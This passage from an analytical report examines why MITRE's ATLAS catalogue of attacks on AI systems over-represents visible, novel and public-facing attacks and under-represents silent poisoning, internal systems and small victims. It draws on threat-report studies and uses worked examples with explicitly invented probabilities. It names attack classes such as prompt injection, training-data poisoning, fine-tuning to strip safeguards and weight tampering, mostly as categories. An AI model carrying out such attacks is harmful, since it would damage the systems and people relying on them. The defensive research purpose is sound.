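| Technology, telecoms, engineering and consulting | Booz Allen Hamilton, Fujitsu, Microsoft, Verizon Business | Intel | Siemens, Sopra Steria |
| Healthcare | HCA Healthcare | None | None |
| Industry bodies | None | Cloud Security Alliance, FS-ISAC (through which financial firms share threat information) | None |

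The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's project page, *Secure AI v1.0*, lists "funding research participants" separately from non-profit ones, so some participants help pay for the work. Nearly all participants are large firms or sell security or technology. Neither list includes a public authority, a school or a small business that only uses AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also absent, although the catalogue includes attacks on their models. The lists show whose staff were in regular contact with the people choosing the cases, but not which participant supplied which case, so they cannot prove that the membership shaped the selection.

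Five banks and a finance industry body should know a good deal about attacks on fraud models, but that knowledge need not become public. MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative, announced in October 2024, accepts incidents from anyone and passes anonymised data to a group of trusted contributors. An organisation that submits an incident is considered for membership of that group. In its fact sheet, MITRE also distinguishes the case studies on its public website from protected or anonymised reports within its community. A bank could therefore tell MITRE about a poisoned model without any case study appearing in ATLAS.

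### Scope

MITRE requires that a contributed case study involve a production or commercial target and that the contributor have permission to share it. A paper about an attack on a laboratory model can support a technique with the Feasible label, but it does not qualify as a case study. A confidential incident at a hospital is also excluded, however serious it was, because the contributor does not have permission to share it.

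ATT&CK has a stricter rule. According to MITRE's *Contribute*, it excludes hypothetical techniques, laboratory proofs of concept and behaviour that only red teams have used. It also gives priority to contributions with clear, public references. If ATLAS applied the same exclusions to its case studies, it would lose all 50 exercises.

ATLAS has a broader scope than ATT&CK, which requires evidence that real intruders have used a technique at least once. The broader scope helps users prepare for attacks that criminals have not yet adopted, but a technique with many case studies in ATLAS may be one that researchers like to demonstrate.

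### A worked example

The following example uses invented probabilities to show the effect of the six filters, because nobody has measured the real ones for attacks on machine learning.

Attack A is a prompt injection that makes a company's public chatbot produce something embarrassing. It resembles an example Mengesha and colleagues give of an incident likely to be included, in which a US chatbot's shocking output spreads on social media and the company issues a statement. Attack B is the quiet poisoning of a bank's fraud model. It has several features that Mengesha and colleagues associate with a low chance of inclusion, because the harm is subtle and hard to attribute and the victim has reasons not to disclose it.

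Suppose 1,000 attacks of each kind occur. Each probability below is the chance that an attack passes a filter, given that it has passed all the earlier ones.

| Filter | A: chance of passing | A: attacks left | B: chance of passing | B: attacks left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.8 | 800 | 0.2 | 200 |
| Attribution | 0.9 | 720 | 0.3 | 60 |
| Recording | 0.9 | 648 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Disclosure and reporting | 0.5 | 324 | 0.05 | 1.5 |
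| Capture | 0.5 | 162 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Scope | 0.9 | 146 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

On average, the catalogue ends up with 145.8 cases of attack A and 0.675 of attack B, a ratio of 216 to 1, although the two attacks were equally common. An analyst who used these counts to judge how often each attack occurs would conclude that banks hardly need to worry about poisoning.

The filters produce a difference this large only in combination. Attack A is 4 times as likely as the other attack to pass detection, 3 times as likely to pass attribution, 1.8 times as likely to pass recording and 10 times as likely to pass disclosure, which makes it 216 times as likely to pass all four. Both attacks are equally likely to pass capture and scope, so those filters shrink the catalogue without changing its proportions. If the bank were as willing to disclose as the chatbot's owner, the ratio would still be nearly 22 to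 1.

The ratio depends heavily on the invented figures. It would fall to 13.5 to 1 if attack B's chances of detection, attribution, recording and disclosure were all twice as high, and rise to 3,456 to 1 if they were all half as high. The example therefore does not provide a correction factor for ATLAS, but it shows that moderate differences at several stages can produce a very large difference at the end. This is what Mengesha and colleagues mean when they write that the biases "compound multiplicatively".

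A case study in their own paper suggests that real gaps can be even wider. They estimated that in about 4 million conversations in the United States in 2025, a user sought support over suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged such harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for that year, six of which described individual cases. The comparison is rough, because the estimate extrapolates from figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT, and the database is meant to record events that caused harm or nearly did, not every bad answer. It also concerns failures, not attacks. Still, any one such conversation clearly had only a tiny chance of leading to an entry.

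### Why exercises get through so easily

A researcher who carries out an exercise knows that an attack is taking place and which model it targets, and keeps notes because the results are worthless without them. The attack is therefore almost certain to be detected, attributed and recorded, and most researchers who attack a commercial product intend to publish.

Suppose that researchers, with the owners' permission, poison fraud models 1,000 times using the same method as attack B. If the probabilities are 1 for detection, attribution and recording, 0.8 for disclosure, and the same 0.5 and 0.9 as before for capture and scope, the catalogue would receive 360 cases. An exercise would be 533 times as likely to enter the catalogue as the same attack by a criminal. If the researchers sent their own write-ups to MITRE, as Trend Micro did, the chance of capture would also be higher.

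Exercises are filtered even before detection, because somebody has to choose the system and have access to it. Anybody with an account can test a public chatbot, but an outsider cannot normally reach a bank's training data. Christey and Martin's account of how a flaw reaches a vulnerability database also starts with a researcher who chooses a piece of software and brings particular skills and tools to it.

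One person's choice of what to look for can change the statistics. In August 2008, a single researcher used simple but effective methods to find "symlink" flaws, in which an attacker plants a shortcut that tricks a program into opening the wrong file. His reports alone caused a significant spike in that category. Starting in 2012, two other researchers caused a similar spike in the number of flaws recorded for one product. ATLAS is far smaller than the databases Christey and Martin maintained, so a few energetic contributors can affect it more.

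Exercises thus add detail about systems that researchers can reach and do little to fill the gap left by attack B.

### Biases that the maintainers of other catalogues describe

Specialists noticed similar problems in older security records. *Mapping to ATT&CK® from Narrative Reports* (Pennington, 2020), a MITRE training module, teaches analysts to identify ATT&CK techniques in written accounts of intrusions. It warns of biases in the sources of those accounts and in the analysts themselves.

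The sources have four:

- Availability bias: a vendor's reports lean towards the behaviour that its staff see regularly.
- Visibility bias: the data cover what the vendor's sensors can pick up, which is only part of all activity.
- Victim bias: reports depend on how much interest a victim attracts and how willing it is to talk.
- Novelty bias: marketing and the level of impact influence which reports a vendor writes, so a new group of attackers gets more attention than a familiar one.

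Analysts add their own biases by preferring exciting new threats to repetitive ones, remembering some techniques better than others, and relying on a narrow set of sources. According to Pennington, security vendors wrote 92% of the reports behind ATT&CK's examples of techniques used by attacker groups, the press 5% and governments 3%. By a rough comparison, ATLAS depends less on vendors. Security companies carried out 27 of its exercises and reported eight of its incidents, which together make up about half of its records.

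Christey and Martin divide the biases in vulnerability statistics into four types. Selection bias affects what researchers study and which sources a database's staff monitor. Publication bias affects how much of their work researchers release and which disclosures the staff accept. Measurement bias covers errors in analysing, verifying or grading a flaw. Christey and Martin coined the term "abstraction bias" for differences in what counts as one entry. For example, one database may give ten flaws a single identifier, while another gives the same flaws ten identifiers.

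Neither classification uses the six filters, so the matches below are approximate:

| Stage | Pennington | Christey and Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | No direct match | Selection bias (researchers) |
| Detection | Visibility bias | Selection bias (researchers' tools and methods) |
| Attribution | Availability bias (sources) | Measurement bias (failure to verify) |
| Recording | No direct match | No direct match |
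| Disclosure and reporting | Victim bias, novelty bias (sources) | Publication bias (researchers) |
| Capture | Source bias, novelty bias (analysts) | Selection bias (databases) |
| Scope | No direct match | Publication bias (databases) |
| After entry | Availability bias (analysts) | Abstraction bias, measurement bias |

The match for attribution holds because an investigator who deals with stolen passwords every week will tend to attribute a new incident to them too, and may never check whether somebody manipulated the model. The two classifications are less useful for evidence lost before anyone wrote a report, probably because both start from material that a vendor or researcher already has.

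Abstraction bias comes from how cases are divided into records, which happens after they have passed every filter. MITRE has one record for the ID.me frauds, for example, and four for OpenClaw. Correcting for the filters would therefore not be enough to work out the number of attacks from the number of case studies.

To limit these biases, Pennington suggests that analysts compare their results with colleagues', recalibrate their sources and add others, including their own organisation's data. Pennington also suggests giving priority to known over unknown behaviour, without treating the data as an absolute measure. Comparing results mainly helps with errors in assigning techniques. Analysts can use their organisation's logs to find attacks it never disclosed. For the bank with the poisoned model, those logs would help only if they covered the training data and somebody thought to look there.

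## Which kinds of attack does the record over-represent and under-represent?

Nobody has a complete count of attacks on machine learning systems, so analysts can only compare the case studies with partial evidence. Taxonomies drawn from the research literature list attacks that are technically possible, including some that no victim has reported. In conventional cybersecurity, many organisations report on the same list of techniques, so an outsider can see how much each misses. Neither comparison gives the true rate of any attack on AI, but both help to show which kinds the catalogue over-represents or under-represents.

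### Attacks in the literature that ATLAS lacked

Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, wrote a guide to known attacks for Japan's AI Safety Institute. They sorted the attacks into 11 types by technical method, split one type into six subtypes, and looked for each in ATLAS and in NIST's taxonomy. That makes 16 classes, and they found no ATLAS entry for five of them:

- Attribute inference: an attacker who knows some facts about a person in the training data uses the model's answers to work out another, such as a diagnosis.
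- Property inference: the attacker learns something about the training data as a whole, such as the proportion of patients who came from one hospital.
- Prompt stealing: the attacker reconstructs a prompt from the output it produced, for example from an image that somebody has put on sale.
- Adversarial fine-tuning: the attacker trains a finished model further, on examples chosen to remove its safeguards.
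- Rowhammer: the attacker accesses the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. If those rows hold a model, the flipped bits can change its answers.

NIST's taxonomy had different gaps:

| Attack | Nearest entry in NIST's taxonomy | Entry in ATLAS, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | Reconstruction | None |
| Property inference | Property Inference | None |
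| Prompt stealing | Data Extraction | None |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | None | None |
| Rowhammer | Model Extraction | None |
| Code injection (hiding executable code in a model file) | None | Two entries |

The differences are consistent with the origins of the two lists. NIST surveyed more than 400 publications, and researchers have published a lot on what a model's answers reveal about its training data. ATLAS takes contributions from security companies, which already know how to look for code injection because it works much like ordinary malware.

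MITRE has revised ATLAS since then, and an attack can also appear in the catalogue under another name. The July 2026 data file lists "further fine-tuning the model" as one way to carry out a technique called Poison AI Model, and the entry on how attackers obtain generative AI mentions models fine-tuned to remove their guardrails. Together these cover much of adversarial fine-tuning. Poison AI Model also covers direct changes to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its answers). A Rowhammer attack can make such changes, although the entry does not mention memory chips. An analyst should therefore search the descriptions as well as the names before deciding that ATLAS omits an attack.

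All five classes are hard for a victim to notice. An attacker can infer attributes or properties through ordinary-looking queries while the system works as before. Somebody who fine-tunes a downloaded model does so on their own computer. A flipped bit resembles a hardware fault. But the difficulty of detection can't fully explain why the five were missing, because ATLAS accepts a technique with the Feasible label on research evidence alone. Published papers would have been enough to include all five. Either nobody proposed these attacks to MITRE or the people choosing entries gave priority to others.

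Recent additions suggest what the catalogue's maintainers prioritize. Of the first 52 techniques and sub-techniques in the July 2026 file, MITRE created six that year. Five concern language models, AI agents or the resale of access to AI services, and the sixth, Malicious Link, uses an AI agent as its example.

The five missing classes are good evidence that the list of techniques was incomplete in June 2025, but we can learn little from them about how often anyone uses these attacks. A thief who wants patients' diagnoses, for example, may find it much easier to steal a password to the hospital's records than to infer the diagnoses from a model.

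### How much conventional threat reports miss

ATT&CK is a better test of what threat reports leave out, because MITRE adds a technique only after real intruders have used it. A technique that is in ATT&CK but missing from the reports is therefore not just hypothetical.

For Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top ATT&CK Techniques* (2023), the research firm collected 22 public reports from 2022 and early 2023 that contained statistics on ATT&CK techniques. It then counted how many sources mentioned each technique:

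| Mentioned by | Techniques (of 193) | Sub-techniques (of 401) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 source | 123 (64%) | 59 (15%) |
| At least 3 sources | 100 (52%) | 41 (10%) |
| At least 5 sources | 45 (23%) | 5 (1%) |

More than a third of the techniques and 85% of the sub-techniques did not appear in any of the 22 reports. The 85% figure exaggerates the gap in what organisations observed, because only 13 of the sources reported sub-techniques at all. An organisation that recorded "phishing" may have known whether the email carried a link or an attachment without reporting it.

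What a source reported depended heavily on how the source worked. Firms that respond to incidents reported 103 techniques as a group, and firms that manage their customers' security reported 116. Both kinds of firm often have to reconstruct a whole intrusion. The group that relied on automated sensor data reported 43 techniques, and the group that relied on publicly available information reported 56. Coverage was poorest for the early stages, in which attackers research a target and acquire tools, because that work happens outside the victim's network.

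Splunk's *Zoom. Enhance!* seems at first to contradict this. Splunk, which sells software for analysing computer logs, combined several sources for 2020 to 2022:

- three annual reports each from the security companies Mandiant and Red Canary
- one year of data from CTID
- about 43 alerts from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency

Splunk then compared how often the private organisations and CISA, a public authority, reported the top techniques. The frequencies differed by only 7.5% on average, and CISA's were higher. Both sides had published their findings, so their agreement cannot show whether unpublished incidents look the same.

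The Splunk and Cyentia studies are compatible because they looked at different parts of the list. Suppose attackers use 100 techniques. Two organisations both see the ten most common, one in 30% of its cases and the other in 37.5%, and neither can detect 36 of the others. Their figures for the common techniques differ by 7.5 percentage points, yet both miss more than a third of the list. Splunk measured how much organisations differ on the common techniques, and Cyentia measured how much of the list they miss.

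Some of the figures behind the average in Splunk's comparison also differ widely. In 2022, Mandiant reported that attackers disguised files or information in 51.4% of cases, compared with 19.4% for Red Canary and 14.3% for CISA. Splunk found little consistency across the four sources, although each was fairly consistent with its own earlier reports.

Cyentia's count of missing techniques also depends on the sources it used. Splunk's sources mentioned more than 400 of the 594 techniques and sub-techniques, whereas Cyentia's mentioned about 182. Splunk covered three years and used individual government alerts, which probably included details that annual summaries leave out.

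Larger samples do not necessarily solve the problem. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense collected more than a million security events over 26 months for its Sightings Ecosystem project. The Center warns that the data contain only events that someone detected, and that apparent trends may reflect better detection. Most of the events were also generated by machines and never checked by a person, so false alarms can distort the totals.

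According to Splunk's figures, Red Canary reported the use of command and scripting tools in 5% of cases in 2020 and 53.4% in 2022, while Mandiant's figure for the same technique rose from 30.4% to 44.9%. The two companies have different customers, but a tenfold change in attackers' behaviour should have been more obvious in Mandiant's figures. Changes in what Red Canary could detect, or chose to report, probably account for much of the rise in its figure.

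ATLAS has much less evidence behind it. In September 2025 it contained 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques but only 33 case studies, according to MITRE. Twenty-two reports, many of them summarising large numbers of incidents, left out a third of ATT&CK's techniques, so 33 case studies are unlikely to give a full picture of attacks on AI.

Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 attacks from a dataset with MITRE ATLAS in its name. Of these attacks, 53.6% targeted weaknesses in models, 35.2% weaknesses in data and 11.2% weaknesses in deployment. The 500 attacks cannot be ATLAS case studies, because ATLAS had only 68 in July 2026, so analysts should not use these percentages to describe the case studies.

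### Visible and silent effects

The few poisoning incidents in ATLAS suggest that an attack is more likely to be recorded if outsiders can see it. Tay and VirusTotal are the only two of the 18 incidents in which somebody is known to have corrupted the data a model or detector learned from. Both happened in view of outsiders, and many security companies examine the samples on VirusTotal. ATLAS has no incident in which an attacker poisoned a company's private training data, although organisations told Siva Kumar and colleagues that they feared poisoning more than any other attack.

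An analyst who searches for poisoning may get the impression that such incidents are common. Trend Micro describes its submission to ATLAS as based on "a real-world data poisoning attack", but MITRE classifies the case as an exercise.

Reports of conventional cyberattacks are similarly skewed toward visible attacks. Cyentia's study ranked techniques by how many sources of each type reported them. Data encryption, the main step in a ransomware attack, was in the top ten only for sources based on public information. Cyentia attributes this to the attention that high-profile events receive. Victims also learn of ransomware attacks because the attacker has to ask for payment.

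Infection through a compromised website ranked in the top ten only among incident responders. Cyentia suggests that tracing an infection back to a website requires an investigation. Tracing a model's errors to a few altered training examples is probably at least as difficult.

Attackers can also do some of their preparation offline, where the victim can't see it. In the data file, MITRE gives the example of training a substitute model on which to test an attack. ATLAS has four entries for creating such substitutes, and none has the Realized label. Criminals may skip this step, or they may do it undetected.

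Some silent attacks, such as ShadowRay and the alleged copying of Claude, do reach ATLAS. In both cases, a company with the right expertise was looking for suspicious activity. The catalogue therefore probably under-represents silent attacks, especially on systems that nobody with such expertise monitors.

### Public interfaces and internal systems

More than half of the case studies in ATLAS concern language models and products built on them, many of which anyone with an account can test. The available research data have the same emphasis. Krawczyk and colleagues list 14 collections of prompts for studying prompt injection, the largest with 602,000 samples. Their table of known malicious model files on Hugging Face lists four, from two repositories, and they describe the coverage of such files as very limited.

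The size of a prompt collection is a poor measure of how many attacks took place. One collection contains 199 prompts, but 129 are reworded versions of the other 70. Another, which the reviewers rate as unsuitable for research at present, probably came from a single participant. Large collections mainly show that examples of text-based attacks are easy to produce and save.

Public systems may also suffer more attacks because more people can reach them. A chatbot with a million users is exposed to far more potential attackers than a fraud model on a bank's internal network. Some of the difference in the number of case studies could therefore reflect a real difference in how often these systems are attacked, but nobody can tell how much without knowing how many attacks each kind of system faced.

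Cyentia's results suggest that the difference depends at least partly on who investigates. Incident responders and those who manage customers' security reported roughly two to three times as many techniques as the other groups, and they have the best access to the systems under attack. If more investigators had such access to internal AI systems, they would probably find methods that researchers testing public products have missed. The comparison is indirect, since the groups also differed in their customers and in how they compiled their reports.

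### New and routine methods

Once MITRE has recorded the first use of a method, later uses add little to the catalogue, as the LLM Jacking and ID.me records show. Contributors also have reason to emphasise what is new. Trend Micro, for example, promoted its case study as the first of its kind in ATLAS. A company that found the same weakness later could not have made that claim and might not have submitted a case.

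Reports that give frequencies show how often attackers reuse a method. Mandiant's figures for break-ins through a public-facing application were 16.7% in 2020, 21% in 2021 and 25.8% in 2022. The method was old, but defenders needed to know that it was still common. A record in the style of ATLAS might contain one case study of it, from the year somebody first described it.

New methods are therefore over-represented relative to routine ones. The evidence for this bias is stronger than for the others because it comes from how MITRE divides attacks into records, not from guesses about unseen incidents. The size of the bias depends on how often criminals use a method, since a single case study is an accurate count of a technique they abandon after one attempt but a serious underestimate of one they use every day.

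This bias also affects attempts to rank targets. A study cited by Krawczyk and colleagues documented 89 attack scenarios from ATLAS and the AI Incident Database and found that convolutional neural networks, often used to analyse images, were among the most attacked models. Most of the newer ATLAS records concern language models. The difference reflects what contributors were recording at the time, so attacks on image systems have not necessarily become rarer.

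### Successful and failed attacks

Only three of the 18 incidents clearly failed to achieve the attacker's aim: the phishing pages with altered logos, the malware with a message for AI detectors, and the sabotage of Amazon Q. Most attempts against well-defended systems probably fail, so the true proportion of failures is likely to be far higher, but there is no count of attempted attacks on AI systems to check this against.

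All three had something unusual that gave people a reason to write about them, such as Amazon itself distributing the sabotaged code. An ordinary failed attempt, like a prompt that a chatbot refuses, is unlikely to become a case study.

The resulting proportions can be very misleading. Suppose attackers try a method 10,000 times and succeed 100 times. If 1 in 10 successes and 1 in 1,000 failures reach the catalogue, it will contain about 10 of each. The method will then seem to work about half the time, although its true success rate is 1%.

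Statistics on conventional cyberattacks have a related problem, because sources measure how common a technique is in different ways. Cyentia found that some gave the percentage of cases in which a technique appeared, while others gave its share of detections or of all techniques observed. A detection may be an attempt that a security product blocked, so two companies could publish very different figures for the same technique because only one counted failures.

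If failed attacks rarely reach the catalogue, safety analysts will see few examples of defences that worked, such as the phishing detector's. They may then underestimate existing safeguards and conclude that only a new one would help.

### AI-specific steps and ordinary intrusions

Some attackers deceive or corrupt a model, while others gain access to it by conventional means, such as a stolen password. The record over-represents one approach or the other, depending on whether the exercises are included.

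The catalogue as a whole probably over-represents AI-specific methods. Most of the exercises on language models use prompt injection, and researchers have little reason to publish a demonstration of using a stolen password to access a server that contains a model.

The record is probably missing many real intrusions in which the attacker copied a model. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense gives the example of an attacker who uses PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to run a program from a valid account. One analyst may label this as PowerShell scripting and another as the abuse of a valid account. Both labels would be correct, but neither would show whether the attacker then copied a model. Unless an investigator records that step, nobody will think to send the case to ATLAS.

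MITRE may also record some cases in ATT&CK instead. The October 2026 ATT&CK release added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques, along with a campaign involving an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. An analyst who wants to know how intruders reach AI systems will increasingly need to check both catalogues.

The incidents are harder to interpret. Only six involve an attack on a model or its safeguards, while in seven others the attackers used or abused AI systems in other ways. This could mean that real attackers prefer conventional methods, which are familiar and often sufficient.

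The maturity labels seem to support that explanation. MITRE lists four ways to tamper with a model or the components distributed with it:

| Sub-technique | What the attacker changes | Maturity label |
|---|---|---|
| Embed Malware | Adds malicious code to the model file | Realized |
| Poison AI Model | Changes the model's weights | Demonstrated |
| Modify AI Model Architecture | Adds, removes or alters parts of the model's structure | Demonstrated |
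| Modify Prompt Construction Logic | Changes how the software assembles the text sent to the model | Demonstrated |

Only the method closest to conventional malware has been recorded in a real attack, but it is also the method defenders are best equipped to find. Security companies have scanned files for malicious code for decades, and once they identify a malicious file they can share its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. Krawczyk and colleagues use hashes to identify the malicious models they list.

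A hash does little to detect poisoned weights that nobody has seen before. Krawczyk and colleagues suggest that unusual outputs or suspicious updates might reveal a manipulated model, but they leave developing such indicators to future research. Until defenders have them, the lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that attackers leave model weights alone. The incidents therefore don't show whether AI-specific attacks are rarer than conventional ones or just harder to recognise.

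### The direction of each bias

The grades below apply only to the direction of each bias. None of the comparisons is good enough to estimate its size.

| Contrast | Over-represented in ATLAS | Under-represented in ATLAS | Strength of evidence | Main reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects | Visible | Silent | Moderate | Both known cases of corrupted training data involved services that outsiders could watch, and conventional reports based on public information also favour visible attacks. |
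| Access | Public interfaces | Internal systems | Moderate | Researchers can test public products easily, but these products may also attract more attacks. |
| Novelty | New methods | Routine repetition | Strong | One case study can cover a long campaign, and later uses of a method often add no record. |
| Outcome | Successful attacks | Failed attempts | Moderate | Only three of 18 incidents clearly failed, but nobody has counted the attempts. |
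| Method, all case studies | AI-specific steps | Ordinary intrusions that reach a model | Moderate | Researchers mostly demonstrate AI-specific attacks, and investigators may not record that an intruder reached a model. |
| Method, incidents only | Unclear | Unclear | Weak | Conventional methods are common among the incidents, but they are also easier to detect. |

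## Which victims and attackers are missing from the record?

The record leaves out some kinds of people and organisations, as well as some kinds of attack. None of the 18 incidents in ATLAS has a hospital or a factory as its named target, and none of the known attackers worked for the organisation they attacked. Such attacks may be rare, few hospitals and factories may use AI, or nobody may have reported the attacks to MITRE. An analyst needs to know who counts as a victim before choosing between these explanations.

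### Three meanings of "victim"

The word can refer to the system under attack, the organisation that runs it, or the people who suffer harm. These can be far apart:

| Case | System attacked | Organisation that runs or relies on it | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID.me fraud | ID.me's identity check | ID.me and California's benefits office | People whose identities the man stole |
| Shanghai tax fraud | Face recognition service | The local tax office | People whose photographs and personal details the pair bought |
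| Storm-2139 | Safeguards on the Azure OpenAI service | Microsoft and the customers whose credentials the group used | People shown in the fake intimate images |
| Poisoned hospital model (hypothetical) | Model that ranks patients by urgency | The hospital | Patients who are treated too late |

MITRE uses the word "victim" in more than one sense. An edition of the ATLAS data file, *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems*, refers to "victim organizations" in its description of one tactic. In the record of the Shanghai fraud, which the website PromptRiskDB reproduces, "the victim" is the person the fraudsters impersonated.

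A case study's target field can leave out victims. According to PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing ID.me Identity Verification*, MITRE lists the target of that fraud as California's Employment Development Department, which paid out the money. The people whose identities the fraudster used appear only in the description, so an analyst who relied on the target field alone would overlook them.

That omission can lead to the wrong safeguards. A benefits office that considers only its own losses will try to stop false payments, perhaps with stricter identity checks. But a victim of identity theft needs a quick way to prove they did not file the claim, and stricter checks could make that harder.

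It is also hard to tell what a sum of money in a record measures. According to MITRE, the pair in the Shanghai case collected $77 million. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* gives a similar figure, 500 million yuan or $76.2 million, as the value of the fake invoices. That value may differ from what the fraudsters earned or what anyone lost.

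Companies' own accounts also often leave out the people harmed. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For 383 incidents in which an AI system failed or proved unsafe, the company had disclosed that type of risk before or after the event. In 245 of them, the relevant passages named only the company as harmed, for example through fines or lost revenue.

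Allmendinger and colleagues separate the "AI actor", the organisation that provides or deploys a system, from the "AI subject", whoever the system affects. In ATLAS, an actor is the attacker, so readers need to be careful when combining the two sources. Other databases also mix the roles. In one case, the AI Incident Database lists hackers who exploited a Meta AI system as its deployers, alongside Meta.

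The AI Incident Database has a separate field for harmed parties. Richards and colleagues used it to sort those harmed into eight overlapping groups, including users, employees, members of the public, and people who had no choice about dealing with an AI system, such as job applicants. They also found tentative signs that organisations receive fuller responses than individual users when they are harmed. If so, accounts of harm to individuals will tend to be less detailed, even in a database that records who was harmed.

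### How security companies cover civil society

The best-measured precedent comes from conventional cyberattacks. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) examined how often public threat reports cover attacks on civil society, including activists, journalists and non-governmental organisations. They collected 700 reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 written by security companies and 71 by independent research centres.

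They expected companies to favour attacks with an unusual method, a prominent victim or a prominent attacker, and to neglect civil society groups, which can rarely afford their services. The results fitted this expectation:

| How commercial reports treated threats to civil society | Reports | Share of 629 |
|---|---|---|
| Main focus | 22 | 4% |
| Secondary focus | 30 | 5% |
| Mentioned in passing | 30 | 5% |
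| Not discussed | 547 | 87% |

These percentages do not prove that the reports are biased, because a 13% share would be about right if 13% of attacks were aimed at civil society. Maschmeyer and colleagues therefore looked more closely at three campaigns, including one they linked to APT28, the Russian group that also appears in ATLAS.

Some independent evidence shows whom APT28 targeted. The security company SecureWorks found that 41% of the targets in a 2016 phishing campaign were military and 36% belonged to civil society. Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, found that governments made up 24% of the targets in another campaign and civil society 21%. Civil society was the second-largest group of targets in both campaigns, yet only 15 of the 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned it and just two made it a priority. A share of targets is not directly comparable to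 a share of reports, but the reports gave readers little indication of how often civil society was targeted.

The second campaign, a series of phishing attacks against Tibetan activists, cost the attacker only about $1,000, and no commercial report covered it. Six months after Citizen Lab published its findings, a security company reported on the same attacker, who had by then adopted more sophisticated methods.

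In the third case, companies had evidence of attacks on civil society but left them out. Five commercial reports covered Tropic Trooper, a group that also attacked Tibetan activists. All five discussed only government and business targets, although one cited Citizen Lab's work on the group and another listed a web address containing "tibetnews" among the technical signs of an attack.

Coverage also varied by region. In Africa and South America, the commercial reports identified attacks on civil society only in Egypt. The independent centres wrote far fewer reports but found such attacks in five African countries and in Mexico, Ecuador, Brazil and Paraguay.

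Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that independent centres are also biased, because they choose to study civil society. The study's figures show that commercial reports omit attacks that others can find, but they can't show how many attacks everyone misses. Maschmeyer told Cybersecurity Dive that a more objective dataset for comparison doesn't exist. The sample also ends in 2018, though independent centres still study attacks on civil society. Citizen Lab's *Tall Tales* (2026), based on research with a journalists' organisation, describes two China-aligned groups that targeted journalists.

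Security companies are behind about half of the ATLAS records, so the commercial incentives are similar. But in the exercises, the company picks a product to attack, and there is usually no victim to leave out. The precedent therefore fits best for the eight incidents that security companies reported. A company that found a manipulated model at a small charity and another at a large bank would have more reason to write about the bank.

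### The skew in AI incident databases

Databases of AI harms lean towards the United States and a few large companies. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) studied the May 2024 contents of the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar public collection that also includes controversies.

Of the 905 entries in AIAAIC, 424 (46.9%) listed the United States as their country. The United Kingdom had 59, China 53 and India 21. The country field can refer to where a case originated or where it had its main effect. An American product that harmed people in Kenya might therefore count as American, so we cannot tell from the 46.9% figure where the victims lived.

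The AI Incident Database had 657 entries and no country field. It most often named Tesla (39 entries), Facebook (36) and Google (28) as deployers. Four named contributors had submitted about half of all entries, and the most common news sources were American or British, led by The Guardian. A crash in a country that these outlets rarely cover was much less likely to be included.

Allmendinger and colleagues built a larger and more recent collection by combining the two databases with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) monitor, which groups news reports about AI. They counted 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026 and could match 1,901 of them to company filings from before and after the event. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76% of the matched incidents.

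Much of that concentration comes from the study's design, which could match only companies that file with the SEC. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no such company. OpenAI was outside the sample because it did not file, but it had more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Allmendinger and colleagues also warn that the databases depend on media coverage, miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking organisations. Language models assigned most of the labels, although on samples these agreed well with a human coder's labels.

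In the study, companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the matched incidents, but this counts only reports in their SEC filings, so a company that explained a failure on its blog would not be included. The records named no AI actor in 1,706 of 3,828 incidents involving malicious use. "AI actor" here means the provider or deployer of the AI system, so this figure does not measure how often the attacker was unknown.

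The incident databases are only an indirect guide to ATLAS. Tesla heads their list of deployers largely because its cars crash while driver assistance is on, and a crash can happen without an attacker. Even among the malicious cases, many involve someone using AI to deceive people, as in a deepfake scam, rather than attacking an AI system. The databases also rely mainly on journalists, while ATLAS relies mainly on security companies and researchers. A hospital might be missing from the databases because no reporter heard about its problem, and from ATLAS because no researcher could get access to its model.

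Some of the causes probably overlap, since both groups publish mostly in English and pay attention to famous companies. ATLAS may therefore be skewed in a similar direction, but that doesn't justify applying the 46.9% figure to it.

### Missing victims

The expected number of records for any group of victims depends on how many AI systems the group uses, how often each is attacked, and the recording probability. Very different situations can produce the same result, as these invented figures for one sector show:

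| Explanation | AI systems in use | Attacks per system per year | Recording probability | Expected records per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little AI use | 100 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Few attacks | 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Little disclosure | 2,000 | 0.2 | 0.0025 | 1 |

The sector suffers 20 attacks a year in the first two situations and 400 in the third, but the catalogue looks the same in all three. "Little disclosure" here includes attacks that nobody noticed. An analyst needs evidence from outside the catalogue to tell these explanations apart. Procurement records can show how many systems are in use, audits of models and their logs can reveal attacks, and confidential reports can show how many known attacks never become public.

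**Small firms** are probably missing mainly because their incidents are rarely disclosed. Cybersecurity Dive concluded from the work of Maschmeyer and colleagues that small and medium-sized businesses suffer most from selective reporting, since they are the least likely to get reports relevant to them. Low AI use is a weaker explanation, because small firms can use AI without building it, by installing an add-on or paying for a service. When an attacker tampered with the email add-on for AI agents, any small firm that had installed it was exposed, but the record is about the add-on. Some small firms may therefore already be in ATLAS under a supplier's name. A supplier's list of affected customers would show how many.

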